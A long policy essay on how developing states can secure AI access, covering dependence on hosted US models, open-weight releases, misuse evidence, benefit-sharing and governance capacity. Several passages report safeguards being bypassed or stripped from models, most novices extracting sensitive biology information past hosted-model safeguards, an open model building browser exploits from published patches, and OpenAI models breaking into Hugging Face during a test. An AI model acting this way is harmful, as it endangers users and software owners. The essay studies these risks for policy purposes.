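If the gap between hosted models and cheap substitutes is small, losing a hosted model is mostly a nuisance, since a substitute works nearly as well. If progress is also fast, which "Transform or Die" seems to describe, the difficulty is keeping up. Criminals get the cheap models too, and a ministry that takes three years to approve a computer system would always be defending itself with old tools. If progress is slow, which is presumably the case in "Adopt for Advantage", a poor state has the least to fear from the US government. Whether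 it benefits from AI then depends mainly on electricity, internet connections and people who know how to use the technology.

A country can be in more than one of these situations at once, because the gap differs from task to task. A model well behind the frontier can translate a malaria leaflet into Chichewa if it has been trained on enough Chichewa. Kimi K2.7 could find the flaws in the Amazon report. But Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits flaws better than any other model and nearly all human experts, and if that is true, a central bank that loses access to it has no equal substitute. A sensible government would therefore assess the gap for each service it runs and take most care over the few where it is large.

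### Ways to reduce the dependence

The cheapest precaution is to test an older model in advance as a backup. A customer who had done this in June could have moved from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 the same night. A backup from the same company wouldn't help if an order covered all of its models, so a government might also want a second supplier.

A second supplier helps more if it is in a different country from the first. Suppose that on any given day there is a 1% chance that a particular company's service is down because of its own problems, and a separate 1% chance that Washington has barred foreigners from all American models. A state with one American supplier would lose service for about 7.3 days a year. Adding a second American supplier would reduce this only to 3.7 days, because one order would stop both. If the second supplier were Chinese and had equal but independent risks, the state would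 lose all service for only about three and a half hours a year. The percentages are made up, but American suppliers do share the risk of government restrictions, as Washington showed when it restricted both Anthropic and OpenAI within a fortnight in June.

A Chinese supplier brings its own problems. The Atlantic Council's *The new non-alignment* (2026) notes that Beijing has equivalent authority over its own developers, which must register models with the state before releasing them. A ministry using both suppliers would send its data to two foreign powers and pay to test every service on both models. Washington might also restrict the American contract because of the Chinese one. Chatham House argues that siding with one AI superpower can be the most rational choice for states with limited technical capacity, even though it leaves them exposed if relations worsen. One supplier and a well-tested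 backup may be the best that a country with few engineers can manage.

Contracts can deal with some of the risk by requiring a provider to give notice before it retires a model, return a customer's data and help the customer move elsewhere. But no contract could have kept Fable 5 running in June. Anthropic thought the order was a mistake and obeyed it within hours, as any American company would have had to.

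Putting the servers in the customer's own country doesn't solve this either. Forethought, a research organisation, suggests that countries host secure data centres for frontier companies in return for guaranteed access. The host would gain some bargaining power, since a company with expensive data centres in Kenya has a reason to lobby on Kenya's behalf. But the Atlantic Council points out that the US government has authority over an American company's model wherever it runs. The June order applied regardless of where the servers or users were. Forethought also suggests wide adoption, which makes it costlier for companies to cut a country off, and investment in the companies themselves. Both suit rich or populous countries better than a country like Rwanda, which would be a small customer even if all its offices adopted AI.

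A treaty would at least bind the government that gives the orders, but governments usually keep a national security exception in such agreements, and national security was the ground for the June order. A guarantee of permanent access would also be a bad thing to ask for, because it would prevent anyone from recalling a dangerous model.

Developing states might do better to ask for rules about how a suspension happens. Washington could promise to publish its reasons for a safety suspension within a few days and to apply the suspension to Americans and foreigners alike. Foreigners would then benefit when impatient American users pressed for access to be restored. Washington could also let hospitals and emergency services keep the model briefly while they move to a backup, unless the model itself endangers them. None of this would add much risk.

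The most ambitious remedy is a domestic model. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *Capability club* argues that this is more secure than depending on a superpower, but that catching up would probably cost too much for any one middle power. It reports that the United States and China released 73 cutting-edge models in 2024, while the rest of the world released 13. It recommends that middle powers pool their money. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) likewise argues that they can keep a real choice of technology only by acting together. The Hindustan Times article *Digital swing states* proposes a partnership of India, France and Japan that could credibly threaten to switch suppliers if Washington restricted access to American models. India might well gain from such a club, but a low-income country has little to contribute and would probably end up buying from the club instead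 of from companies in California.

Leicht thinks that if frontier AI proves as decisive as he fears, a country that wants real independence has to compete at the frontier, and anything less is "sovereignty theatre". He may be right about military power, but a state that only wants its clinics and tax offices to keep working through a suspension needs a model that is good enough for those jobs and runs on machines it controls. Few low-income states could train even that from scratch, so most would have to start from weights somebody else had published.

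## Open-weight models that cannot be recalled

Once a developer has published a model's weights, it cannot get the copies back. A hospital that has a copy can therefore keep using the model even if a foreign government orders its access cut off, but the developer also cannot stop a criminal from using it.

### What a state gains

On 29 October 2026 the French company Mistral published the weights of Mistral Large 4, its largest language model, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*. A health ministry with a copy could run the model in its own building, so patients' records would never leave the country. An order like the one that stopped Fable 5 in June could not switch the model off. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, adds that a provider can't change or retire an open-weight model once it is in use. A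 clinic that has tested its copy can therefore expect it to behave the same way next year.

Mistral says the model handles more than 160 languages. It probably handles some of them badly, because many languages have little written text to train on. But the licence allows further training, so a university in Malawi could improve the model's Chichewa without waiting for a foreign company to decide that the work is worth paying for.

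Anyone offering the model to others as a service needs a separate commercial licence from Mistral, so a firm in Lusaka that hoped to sell it to clinics would still have to get the company's permission. Other developers impose fewer restrictions. The Chinese company Z.ai, for example, released GLM-5.3 Flash under the MIT licence, which permits almost any use, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

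Having one open-weight model also doesn't guarantee getting the next. Meta published the weights of its Llama models for years, but Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, lists Meta's Muse Spark, released in April 2026, as available only through hosted access. A ministry that had built its services on Llama could keep using the models it had, but it could not make Meta publish the weights of a successor.

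### What it costs to run a large open model

Mistral Large 4 has about 1.05 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. If each takes 4 bits, or half a byte, the weights fill about 525 GB. A standard server with eight 80 GB chips has 640 GB of memory, so it can hold the weights with about 115 GB left for the conversations the model is handling. At 8 bits per parameter, the weights would fill about 1,050 GB, and the ministry would need two servers.

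The model includes 128 specialised sub-networks, but each step uses only four of them, plus one that is always active, so about 52 billion parameters are active at a time. This makes the model fast for its size but doesn't reduce the memory it needs, because the next step might use any of the sub-networks.

Eight H100 chips at around $30,000 each cost $240,000, and the rest of the machine might bring the price to $300,000. The other costs below are rough guesses for a low-income country.

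| Cost of running one server | Per year |
|---|---|
| Server, spread over four years | $75,000 |
| Electricity and cooling (13 kW at $0.15 per kWh) | $17,000 |
| Two engineers | $40,000 |
| Total | $132,000 |

A small ministry with a budget of $5 million a year, most of it for salaries, would spend 6% of one year's budget on the server. If it spends $150,000 a year on all computing, this one model would use up 88% of that.

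The server would also sit idle most of the time. If it produces 2,000 tokens per second, it can give about 115,000 answers of 500 tokens in an eight-hour day. A ministry with 200 officials who each ask 20 questions a day needs only 4,000 answers a day. That is a million answers over 250 working days, at 13 cents each.

Renting would be far cheaper. AISI estimated that a test using 100 million tokens would cost $46 with GLM-5.2, another large open model from Z.ai, at the developer's advertised prices. At that rate, the ministry's million answers would cost $230 a year. Ordinary answers cost more per token than AISI's tests, which reread a lot of the same text, but even at twenty times the rate the bill would be less than $5,000. The ministry would be paying the other $127,000 for privacy and independence. Renting an open model preserves some independence, since a customer who loses one host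 can move to another company that hosts the same weights.

Smaller models are more realistic for most poor states. GLM-5.3 Flash has 320 billion parameters, so at 4 bits per parameter it would fit on three 80 GB chips, which together cost about $90,000. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year. If that still holds, a district hospital could run something close to last year's best model on a good desktop computer.

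A state that runs an open-weight model locally still depends partly on the United States. A Brazilian ministry, for example, could download the weights for free but would apparently need an American licence to import the chips to run them.

### What everyone loses

AISI points out that once a provider publishes a model's weights, it permanently loses the power to watch for misuse, improve safeguards and ban users, because people can copy the model and run it where nobody can monitor them. Anyone who has the weights can also weaken or remove the safeguards trained into them. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that Anthropic did this with Z.ai's GLM-5.3.

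Mistral reports that its model, as published, refuses 96.6% of malicious requests about cyberattacks. That figure may help in judging the risk from a casual user who downloads the model and types in a malicious request, but it is of very little use in judging the risk from a criminal group with an engineer who can modify the model.

A mistake is also much harder to correct in an open-weight model. After the Amazon jailbreak, Anthropic could give every user of Fable 5 a new filter at once. Mistral could publish a safer version of its model but couldn't make anyone switch.

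Open weights don't fit the toy model well, because a developer can't publish weights for Rwanda alone. Releasing them gives every state, company and criminal access at once, and this creates almost all the added danger. When a Rwandan ministry downloads the weights a month later, the danger barely increases.

### How far open models trail closed ones

The best closed models are still ahead of the best open ones. Researchers measure the lag by finding a closed model that performs about as well as a given open model and counting the months between their releases. Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open model released in April 2026, scored about 152 on Epoch AI's index of general capability. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, scored 153.

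AISI compared two Chinese open models with earlier closed ones on hacking tasks. Its US government counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also tested GLM-5.2.

| Who measured | What they measured | Open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General capability | Average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| CAISI | General capability | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| CAISI | Cyber capability | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
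| AISI | Short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI | Short cyber tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 months |
| AISI | Long simulated attacks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Cyber capability | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

These figures agree fairly well, considering that the three organisations used different tests. But open developers may need longer than the four-month lag to catch up. The average gap on Epoch AI's index was 8 points, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

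It is also unclear whether the gap is closing. AISI had found that open models released between January and September 2025 lagged by 6 to 10 months, so the gap has narrowed on its latest figures. Epoch AI's October 2026 figure for GLM-5.3 is at the low end of that earlier range, though on a different test. CAISI found that Kimi K3 was better at hacking than GLM-5.2 but still well behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder.

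AISI warned that its results did not predict whether open models would match Claude Mythos Preview's recent jump in hacking ability. Kumari reports that an open model, GLM-5.3, soon came close on at least one test. It built complete working attacks on part of Google's Chrome browser in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. The tests were Anthropic's own, and the company has a commercial reason to make open rivals look dangerous. But if the results are right, anyone could download a model nearly as capable as Mythos Preview on this task less than five months after Anthropic had judged Mythos too dangerous to release. The company had expected this to take longer when it made its forecast in June.

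### What defenders can do with the delay

An early start can help defenders a great deal. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026 after it received Mythos Preview, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. It had fixed roughly 420 in the previous 14 months.

Whether a lag of a few months gives enough time to patch depends on the slowest step. Suppose it takes one month to find a flaw with a closed model, and the software's developers take two months to produce a patch, as PHP's did. If open models are four months behind, a ministry then has one month to install the patch before attackers get a model that can find the same flaw. If installation takes three months, the ministry is exposed for two. With a seven-month lag, it would finish a month early.

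That calculation overstates the defenders' advantage, because attackers can also learn about a flaw from its patch. Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 the security fixes that Mozilla had published in Firefox's public code but had not yet sent to users. For each of six successive Firefox releases, the model used such fixes to build an attack that worked on anyone who opened a malicious web page, for roughly $1,000 each. Each attack took 12 to 48 hours, according to *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026), an article on a Russian technology site. Mozilla fixed the underlying flaw on 27 October. The same approach failed on Chrome even after the researchers spent about $100,000, so the result may not apply to all software.

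When a closed model helps to write a patch, someone with an open model can use that patch to find the flaw it fixes. The blogger jyn thinks that getting fixes installed is now the hard part, and the countries that install them most slowly have the most to lose if a developer publishes a capable model's weights early.

### Evidence of misuse

The best evidence on biological weapons comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), an experiment in which 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt five tasks. Together, the tasks resembled the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use leading AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Nobody taught either group the methods.

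Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. At growing cells, 69% of the group with AI succeeded, compared with 55% of the group without it, though that difference could also be due to chance. Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

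This is only partly reassuring, because so few people finished that the experiment could have detected only a very large effect. The results are compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or raising it more than two and a half times. Hong and colleagues also pooled all the tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance, and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also got further through nearly all the intermediate steps.

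The trial used mid-2025 models without safety filters, so they are a reasonable stand-in for open-weight models. But open models have since improved. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 to be about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which came out in December 2025, after the trial had ended. That comparison isn't specific to biology, so it doesn't show that GLM-5.2 would help a novice more than the models in the trial would. Still, the trial can't be treated as a test of the models people can download now.

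AI helps novices much more with computer-based biology problems. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate on these problems as novices with only the internet. Knowing the right answer evidently doesn't give someone the manual skill to handle samples or keep cells alive. A trained biologist who already has those skills might gain more from the answers, but neither study tested that.

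Zhang and colleagues also found that about 90% of participants had little difficulty getting sensitive information from the models despite their safeguards. The participants used hosted models, so in 2025 the safeguards on hosted models were probably weaker than people usually assume when they contrast them with open-weight models. Providers have since added stronger filters, as Anthropic did with Fable 5.

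The evidence that open models could do harm is much stronger for cyberattacks. Kumari reports that Anthropic's researchers, working in an isolated test environment, used GLM-5.3 Flash to build an attack from two known flaws. It cost $20.40 and took 20 minutes of human attention and eight hours of work by the model. There is less evidence of what criminals do with open models. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) described people on Russian-language forums discussing how easily they could get GLM-5.2 to help with hacking. This shows interest but doesn't establish that any attack took place.

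Better evidence may be slow to arrive. A company that hosts a model can search its records for misuse. But when a criminal runs an open model on his own server, investigators may recover the malicious program without learning which model wrote it. A lack of known cases is therefore weaker evidence of safety for open models than for hosted ones.

### The dispute over release

Supporters of open release say it gives most countries the only access they can count on. ORF Middle East, a think tank, notes that only a few hundred approved organisations get the most capable American models for cyber defence, and that those who choose them can't predict who will be attacked next. It argues that open models may be the only realistic basis for most states' cyber defence in the near term.

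Its main example is a July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, the platform where many developers publish their weights. OpenAI's models broke into the platform during an internal test. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more.

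The July case shows that open models can be useful in an emergency, and that some of the danger they defend against comes from closed models. But Hugging Face is an AI company with many specialists. A tax office in Lilongwe with the same model and no security engineers would have fared much worse.

Others accept open release but want defenders to have time first. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. During that time the company tested it with vetted security partners, then published the weights. Mistral offered its new model only in hosted form for about three weeks before releasing it, and still keeps a specialised cybersecurity version for selected partners.

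Two weeks is long enough to test a model and perhaps to strengthen its safeguards, though a determined user can remove them. Repairing the world's software would take longer, since PHP's developers alone needed two months. A delay meant to protect users would have to last until the most important patches had reached their machines. Including national response teams from poorer countries among the partners who get the model early would also help.

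A delay reduces the value of access, which was 5 for each state in the earlier example. If a model stays useful for two years, waiting two months loses a twelfth of that value, or about 0.42. If a catastrophe would do 1,000 in harm to each state, the delay makes up for this loss by lowering the chance of one by 0.042 percentage points, or by preventing everyday damage worth 0.42. These numbers are invented, like the earlier ones, but they suggest that a state can ask for a short delay without giving up much.

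Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, takes a stricter view and says the industry shouldn't publish dangerous capabilities at all. He thinks Delangue's claim is overstated, because attackers move faster than defenders. He says a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can adapt.

It is hard to decide which models count as dangerous. A strict limit on hacking ability would also deny weights to the tax office in Lilongwe. Any limit would bind only the developers who accept it. According to The Next Web, the White House's voluntary scheme for reviewing models' cyber risks reportedly doesn't cover open models yet, and several of the leading open developers are Chinese. Once one developer publishes a model above the limit, the others' restraint achieves much less.

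The argument for a limit is stronger in biology than in cybersecurity. Given a few months, a software company can fix a flaw and send the repair to millions of machines, which makes a model that can exploit the flaw less dangerous. Vaccines, by contrast, may take months or years to develop and longer to reach poor countries, so delaying a model that really helped people make a pathogen would mostly postpone the danger. It seems sensible to withhold the weights of such a model and stage the release of models that are good at hacking, although this depends on developers being able to tell the two kinds apart before release.

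### What a state that objects to imposed risk can ask for

A state can download weights that are already public and still object to the decision to publish them. Attackers have the same files whether or not Rwanda's government uses them, so by refusing, Rwanda would lose the benefits and protect nobody. The exception is a state that makes a model more dangerous, for instance by training it to attack networks, and then releases the new version.

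Asking a developer to publish a new model is different because the release affects everyone. Suppose Rwanda persuades a company to release a model for Africa's benefit. People in Malawi are then exposed to whatever criminals do with it, though they had no say in the release. The release may still be justified, but not by Rwanda's need alone. If the model adds more danger than each state gains, states that jointly request it make themselves worse off, as with any other joint request for access.

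Open release has one advantage under Hansson's criterion of a fair system of risk-taking, because everyone who bears the risk may also download the model. But a village without electricity gains nothing from permission to download it. A government that justifies a release by its benefits to the poor should be able to say who will run the model for them and who will pay for the server.

The official requests, in the Global Digital Compact on open models and from the Group of 77 on "foundational models", make no exception for models that would be dangerous if misused. The Group also wants technology companies to answer for the harm they cause, but a company can prevent very little harm after it releases a model's weights. Accountability would therefore have to apply mainly to the decision to release them. The Group could ask developers, before releasing a model's weights, to let outsiders test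 it, publish the results and wait until critical patches have reached users.

The two demands conflict most over cyber defence, because the same skill that makes a model useful to a national response team makes its weights dangerous to release. A state could ask for vetted hosted access to the newest model now, and for its weights once defenders have had time to fix the flaws it finds. The state's response team would depend on a foreign provider during those months, but could fall back on the latest open-weight model if the provider cut off access.

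## Capacity-building, shared computing and money

A state that downloads an open-weight model still needs machines to run it on, people who can adapt it and money to pay for both. Few low-income countries have enough of any of these, so developing states also ask richer ones for help. Benefit-sharing means deliberate efforts to widen or speed up other countries' access to AI's benefits. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes three kinds, in which a donor shares the resources used to make AI systems, access to the finished systems, or the money made from AI.

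### What each kind of help requires

Development resources include computing power, skilled people, data and knowledge of how to train models. Each is often of little use without the others. If a donor gave a university in Malawi 100 H100 chips, the university would need about 160 kW of reliable power to run and cool them. At $0.15 per kWh, that power would cost over $200,000 a year, not including engineers' salaries. Engineers may also leave the country after they are trained. Dennis and colleagues cite a report that only a fifth of AI researchers trained in India were still there in 2022.

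Physical chips are also hard to take back, while cloud credits (prepaid time on someone else's machines) are easier to withdraw, whether for good or bad reasons.

Access to finished systems requires less of the recipient, who mainly needs a device, an internet connection and the ability to pay. In January 2025 a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month everywhere, which was at least a fifth of average monthly income in low-income countries. A company could charge less in Malawi than in Germany, but some customers in Germany would then disguise their location to get the lower price. How much risk this access adds depends on the system, since a program that looks for tuberculosis in chest X-rays, for example, would not help anyone break into a bank.

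Money is the most flexible of the three because a government could spend it on nurses if it needed them more than chatbots, provided it had an honest way to distribute the money. Under one proposal, the Windfall Clause, AI companies would promise to give away part of any future profits above a very high threshold. Alternatively, a public fund could buy shares in AI companies and pay the dividends to poorer countries.

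Giving a clinic money adds almost nothing to δ, the danger from wider access. Money can also make a risk fairer in Hansson's sense, though it doesn't reduce the risk. But a country that depends on AI dividends has a reason to oppose limits on AI companies. The dividends also arrive only if AI goes well, because after a catastrophe there might be no profits to share.

| What a donor shares | What the recipient already needs | Benefit | Risk |
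|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Electricity, engineers, data | Can train, adapt and run models | Can train dangerous models; chips are hard to take back |
| Training for engineers | Schools, and jobs that keep graduates at home | Can adapt and repair systems without foreign help | Low, though a few may misuse their skills |
| Local-language data | People to collect and check it | Models work better for local users | Low, if it protects privacy |
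| Training methods | Computing power, engineers, data | Less repeated research | Helps everyone build powerful models, permanently |
| General-purpose models | Internet or servers | Many uses at once | Misuse, especially with open weights |
| Narrow applications | Staff who will use them | Better clinics, farms or tax offices | Mostly local mistakes |
| Money | An honest way to distribute it | Can meet whatever need is greatest | Little directly, but a stake in AI profits may weaken support for limits |

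### Adapting models that already exist

The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) advises most developing countries not to try to build frontier models in the near future. The Bank says they should adopt existing tools, then adapt them to local conditions, and only later try to advance the technology themselves. It expects adaptation to bring the biggest benefits. It cites an AI tool in Nigeria that recommended far too many laboratory tests because it had learned what doctors do in high-income countries.

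Some of its successful cases are modest and useful, and don't require a model that can find flaws in a web browser. Kenya's judiciary used AI to assign more than 10,000 court cases a year to over 1,500 mediators, which helped reduce a backlog. In the Indian state of Telangana, AI weather forecasts led some small farmers to spend up to a third more on their farms and saved others as much as $560 each.

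But good evidence is scarce. The Bank reports that only 0.2% of articles on AI in health care measure its effect on patients' health or on the quality or efficiency of care. A government that follows the advice to adopt and adapt may therefore spend money on AI that doesn't work.

Adapting a model adds little risk when its weights are already public. But adaptation depends on someone continuing to publish weights, and the Bank finds that the share of newly released "notable" models that are open has fallen steadily since 2020. To limit dependence, the Bank recommends using several providers and making it easy to switch between them, according to Financial Express.

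This advice gives the Group of 77 less than it asked for. A country that adapts other people's models has more control than a "mere consumer", but it still has no say in how fast frontier AI advances. The alternative, though, is very expensive. Grigorian (2026) discusses the cost in *Developing Countries Can't Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race*, a blog post for the Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank. He warns that public debt leaves many governments little room for costly AI industrial policies, and that they often measure the full cost of these policies poorly. He thinks they can still afford to improve governance and make it easier for businesses to use AI productively.

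### Why cheap electricity may not attract data centres

Some countries with cheap electricity, such as Kyrgyzstan, hope to earn money from AI by selling computing power abroad. In the World Bank working paper *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough*, Lokshin (2026) tests this idea with a trade model of 85 countries and finds that production costs differ by only 12–20%.

The spread is narrow because hardware makes up about 90% of the cost of computing, and chips cost much the same everywhere. Suppose an hour on a chip costs $1.50, of which $1.35 is hardware. Even a country with free electricity and buildings could undercut that price by only 15 cents.

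In the model, a buyer also counts the delay in sending data over long distances and a "sovereignty premium", an extra cost it assigns to computing in a country it doesn't trust. For example, a bank in Frankfurt might be able to buy computing from Kyrgyzstan for 100 or from a trusted country for 115. If the bank adds a 20% premium for distrust, it counts the Kyrgyz offer as 120 and chooses the trusted country. When Lokshin includes these premiums, developing countries lose nearly all the exports they could otherwise have sold to rich buyers.

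Borrowing costs also matter more than electricity costs. If a local operator pays 10 percentage points more for capital than a big Western cloud company, each chip-hour costs it about $0.29 more, roughly four times the difference in electricity costs among the twenty cheapest producers.

The result depends on how large the premiums are, and distrust is much harder to measure than an electricity bill. But the pattern of investment fits the model. Kyrgyzstan is the cheapest potential producer of the 85 and has only 5 MW of data centres, while Malaysia, India and Brazil attract far more investment with middling costs. (Malaysia and Brazil have since become subject to the American licence requirement for chips, which won't help.)

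This suggests that donors might do more by guaranteeing loans than by subsidising a power station. It also means that enforceable data rules and stable regulation can earn a country money as well as protect its people. But a country can't fix all of the distrust this way, because some of it comes from geopolitics. A Kyrgyz regulator could do excellent work and still fail to persuade a European bank that worries about Kyrgyzstan's neighbours.

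### What the UN, China and India have offered

The largest UN proposal is a Global Fund for AI, which Secretary-General António Guterres described in *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025). It would start with $1–3 billion and help the least prepared countries acquire a minimum of skills, computing power, data and models, along with a national AI strategy. If it raised $1 billion and split it equally among the 25 low-income countries over four years, each would get $10 million a year. That would be enough to run about 75 of the eight-chip servers described earlier, or fewer servers and a lot of training.

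In February 2026 Guterres set a target of $3 billion for the fund, according to UN India. In July he announced that he would put the proposal to the General Assembly (ABC Color, *La ONU propone un pacto mundial para proteger a los niños*, 2026). On 17 July, a year after describing the fund, he was still promising to present recommendations for it "soon" (Berker, *UN chief urges inclusive global governance for AI*, 2026). The fund did not yet exist at that point.

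The UN has made more progress on a network for exchange and cooperation in capacity-building. *Global AI Governance Takes Center Stage* cites an announcement by Fudan University in Shanghai that the founders launched the network in Geneva in July 2026, around the time of the Global Dialogue. The network can help countries find teachers and share lessons, but it doesn't replace funding.

China made shared benefits one of the three main principles of its Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023, and promised to support AI infrastructure in poorer countries and give them access to AI products. Its capacity-building plan of September 2024 included ten training courses and seminars, mainly for developing countries, by the end of 2025. If each took 30 people, they would train 300 in total, or about two for each developing state. In July 2025 China also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation,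 provisionally based in Shanghai. It could give poorer states a regular place to negotiate, though its host, China, would be one of the two powers they want to influence.

India has mostly paid for its own programme. In March 2024 its cabinet approved about 104 billion rupees (roughly $1.25 billion) over five years for the IndiaAI Mission, with 44% of it for computing. Private companies own the chips, and the government pays part of the users' bills. By late 2025 the government said that about 38,000 chips were available for around 65 rupees (75 cents) an hour. At that price, a university could use eight of them for a month for about $4,400, instead of buying a server for $300,000.

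These are the clearest results of the three programmes, but the number of available chips doesn't show what people made with them. India is also much better placed than most developing states to run such a programme because, unlike Malawi, it has a large software industry and a domestic market that can keep the chips in use.

### Five difficulties

Dennis and colleagues identify five reasons benefit-sharing might fail or do harm. It might be redundant, because markets would spread the benefits anyway. It might be intractable, because those who would have to pay don't want to. It might also increase the risks, be constrained by geopolitics, or give powerful states a means of coercion.

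There is some evidence that public funding for AI access can be redundant, paying for use that would have happened anyway. The World Bank notes that poorer countries widely adopted the steam engine about 80 years after rich ones, and computers and the internet about 20 years after. Middle-income countries produced half of ChatGPT's traffic within six months of its release, but the service had hardly reached low-income countries by April 2025. Some Indian companies would have rented chips at the full price without India's subsidy. The proposed UN fund is much less likely to be redundant than that subsidy, since it would concentrate on countries that private investors avoid.

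The UN fund's main problem so far has been raising money. Governments have a poor record of keeping aid promises. In 2023 only five of 31 rich donor countries exceeded the UN's target of giving 0.7% of national income in aid. Guterres has suggested that technology platforms could voluntarily give 0.01–0.05% of the value of certain transactions. At 0.01%, raising $3 billion would take $30 trillion of transactions, and each platform would have a reason to let the others pay. A somewhat similar charge on airline tickets took nearly twenty years to raise over $2.5 billion for global health.

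Larger pledges may not materialize. In early 2025, African leaders and their partners resolved to create a $60 billion AI fund, twenty times the UN target. The United Nations warns that several recent announcements had no clear source of money. It adds that even if the African fund covered the whole continent, 48 vulnerable countries elsewhere might get nothing from the new funds.

Donors could raise money sooner by making binding pledges for 10 to 20 years and selling bonds against them. They have done this for vaccines, which may protect a child for life. But a server may be worth replacing after four years, so donors could still be paying for machines long after recipients had discarded them. This method therefore suits training and power lines better than chips.

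The danger from the UN fund would be small, because its first recipients would get only a basic amount of computing power. India's pool could pose a greater danger. If all 38,000 chips were as fast as H100s and one user had them all, that user could train a model above the Diffusion Rule's threshold of 10²⁶ operations in about 76 days. In practice the pool contains different chips and serves many users, and the government can stop subsidising a project. This is a good reason to share computing power, at least in large amounts, through a pool with known users instead of handing out chips. Dennis and colleagues also worry that more developers at the frontier could increase the pressure to skip safety tests. That could eventually apply to India, but hardly to the countries the UN fund is meant to help.

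Geopolitics limits each programme differently. India can subsidise chips only if it can buy them. American companies may be more cautious about selling to a country that joins a Chinese-led organisation. The United States wants other countries to use American AI, but it has not always spent much on this. Between January 2020 and September 2023, its Export-Import Bank approved nearly $8 million to help foreign buyers purchase American AI, about the price of 27 of those servers.

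Coercion is easiest when one donor supplies something that the recipient can't replace. A pooled UN fund would reduce that danger, especially as Guterres wants recipients represented on its steering committee. A bilateral programme offers less protection because a single government can end it, whether that is China or the United States. India makes the decisions in its own programme but still uses foreign chips.

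Another of the UN's ideas is that creditors could cancel a country's debt if it invested an equivalent amount in AI. This would keep the money in the country, which is a real gain. But a government that owed $50 million would still have to spend $50 million, and spend it on AI even if its hospitals needed it more. That might be a poor use of debt relief for the indebted countries that Grigorian describes.

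### Help with governing AI

Helping a country to govern AI is different from helping it to use AI, although the UN usually calls both "capacity-building". A government needs at least three groups of people to govern AI. Evaluators test whether a system works and what harm it can do. An incident-response team finds out what happened when something goes wrong and limits the damage. Regulators set and enforce rules.

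An evaluator who tried the Nigerian tool on local patients' records before a hospital bought it could have found that it ordered too many tests. The hospital would then have saved money, and patients would have avoided needless procedures. Such testing helps meet both the demand for access and the demand for protection. An incident-response team likewise keeps a tax office running and notices if a foreign AI agent breaks into it, which the Indian organisations that CERT-In described had failed to do. In the toy model, this help raises the ordinary benefits of access (b) and the reduction in local damage (d), while δ stays near zero or falls.

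Patches for widely used software also serve both demands, and so might AI that spots disease outbreaks early, which Dennis and colleagues suggest sharing for everyone's security. But a government with good evaluators can judge whether other kinds of help are worth having, rather than having to trust the seller or donor.

The World Bank recommends that developing countries, because their regulatory capacity is limited, start with voluntary industry standards, such as independent audits and testing protocols, and use existing laws where markets don't protect people. This is sensible for a ministry with few lawyers and no engineers. However, the Group of 77 has said that voluntary approaches alone are not enough for systemic risks, and a ministry that can't understand an audit can't judge its quality.

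The capacity to govern AI can also do harm. An agency that learns to monitor how people use AI could use this ability against journalists, and a slow licensing office could keep a useful diagnostic tool out of hospitals for years. Donors should therefore care about courts and privacy law as well as technical skill.

Current programmes fund some of this, but rarely as their main item. The UN's minimum capacity for the least prepared countries is supposed to equip legislators, regulators and officials to write effective laws. Its components are skills, computing, data, models, a strategy and international collaboration, but they don't specifically include evaluators or an incident-response team. UN agencies already help governments assess their readiness for AI and write policies, and the UN says these efforts need more money and better coordination. India allocated about 0.2% of its original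 budget, or roughly $2.5 million over five years, to "Safe and Trusted AI".

Philanthropists have noticed the gap. Gulf News' *AI investment boom leaves social impact behind* (2026) describes a paper by the Emirates Foundation and the consultancy Oliver Wyman that lists independent evaluation among the things that may be too local or too long-term for investors and governments to fund. According to the paper, under 1% of AI investment goes to social impact. A philanthropic foundation has an interest in making this case for more philanthropy, but the Indian budget points to the same gap.

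A basic service would not cost much. If a country hired 20 evaluators, incident responders and regulators at $30,000 each and spent another $400,000 on training, computing and outside experts, it would spend $1 million a year. Doing this in all 25 low-income countries for four years would cost $100 million, or a thirtieth of the UN fund's target. Finding and keeping staff would be harder, since a good evaluator in Lilongwe could probably earn far more working remotely for a foreign company. Countries with few engineers could share a regional team, as they might for cyber defence.

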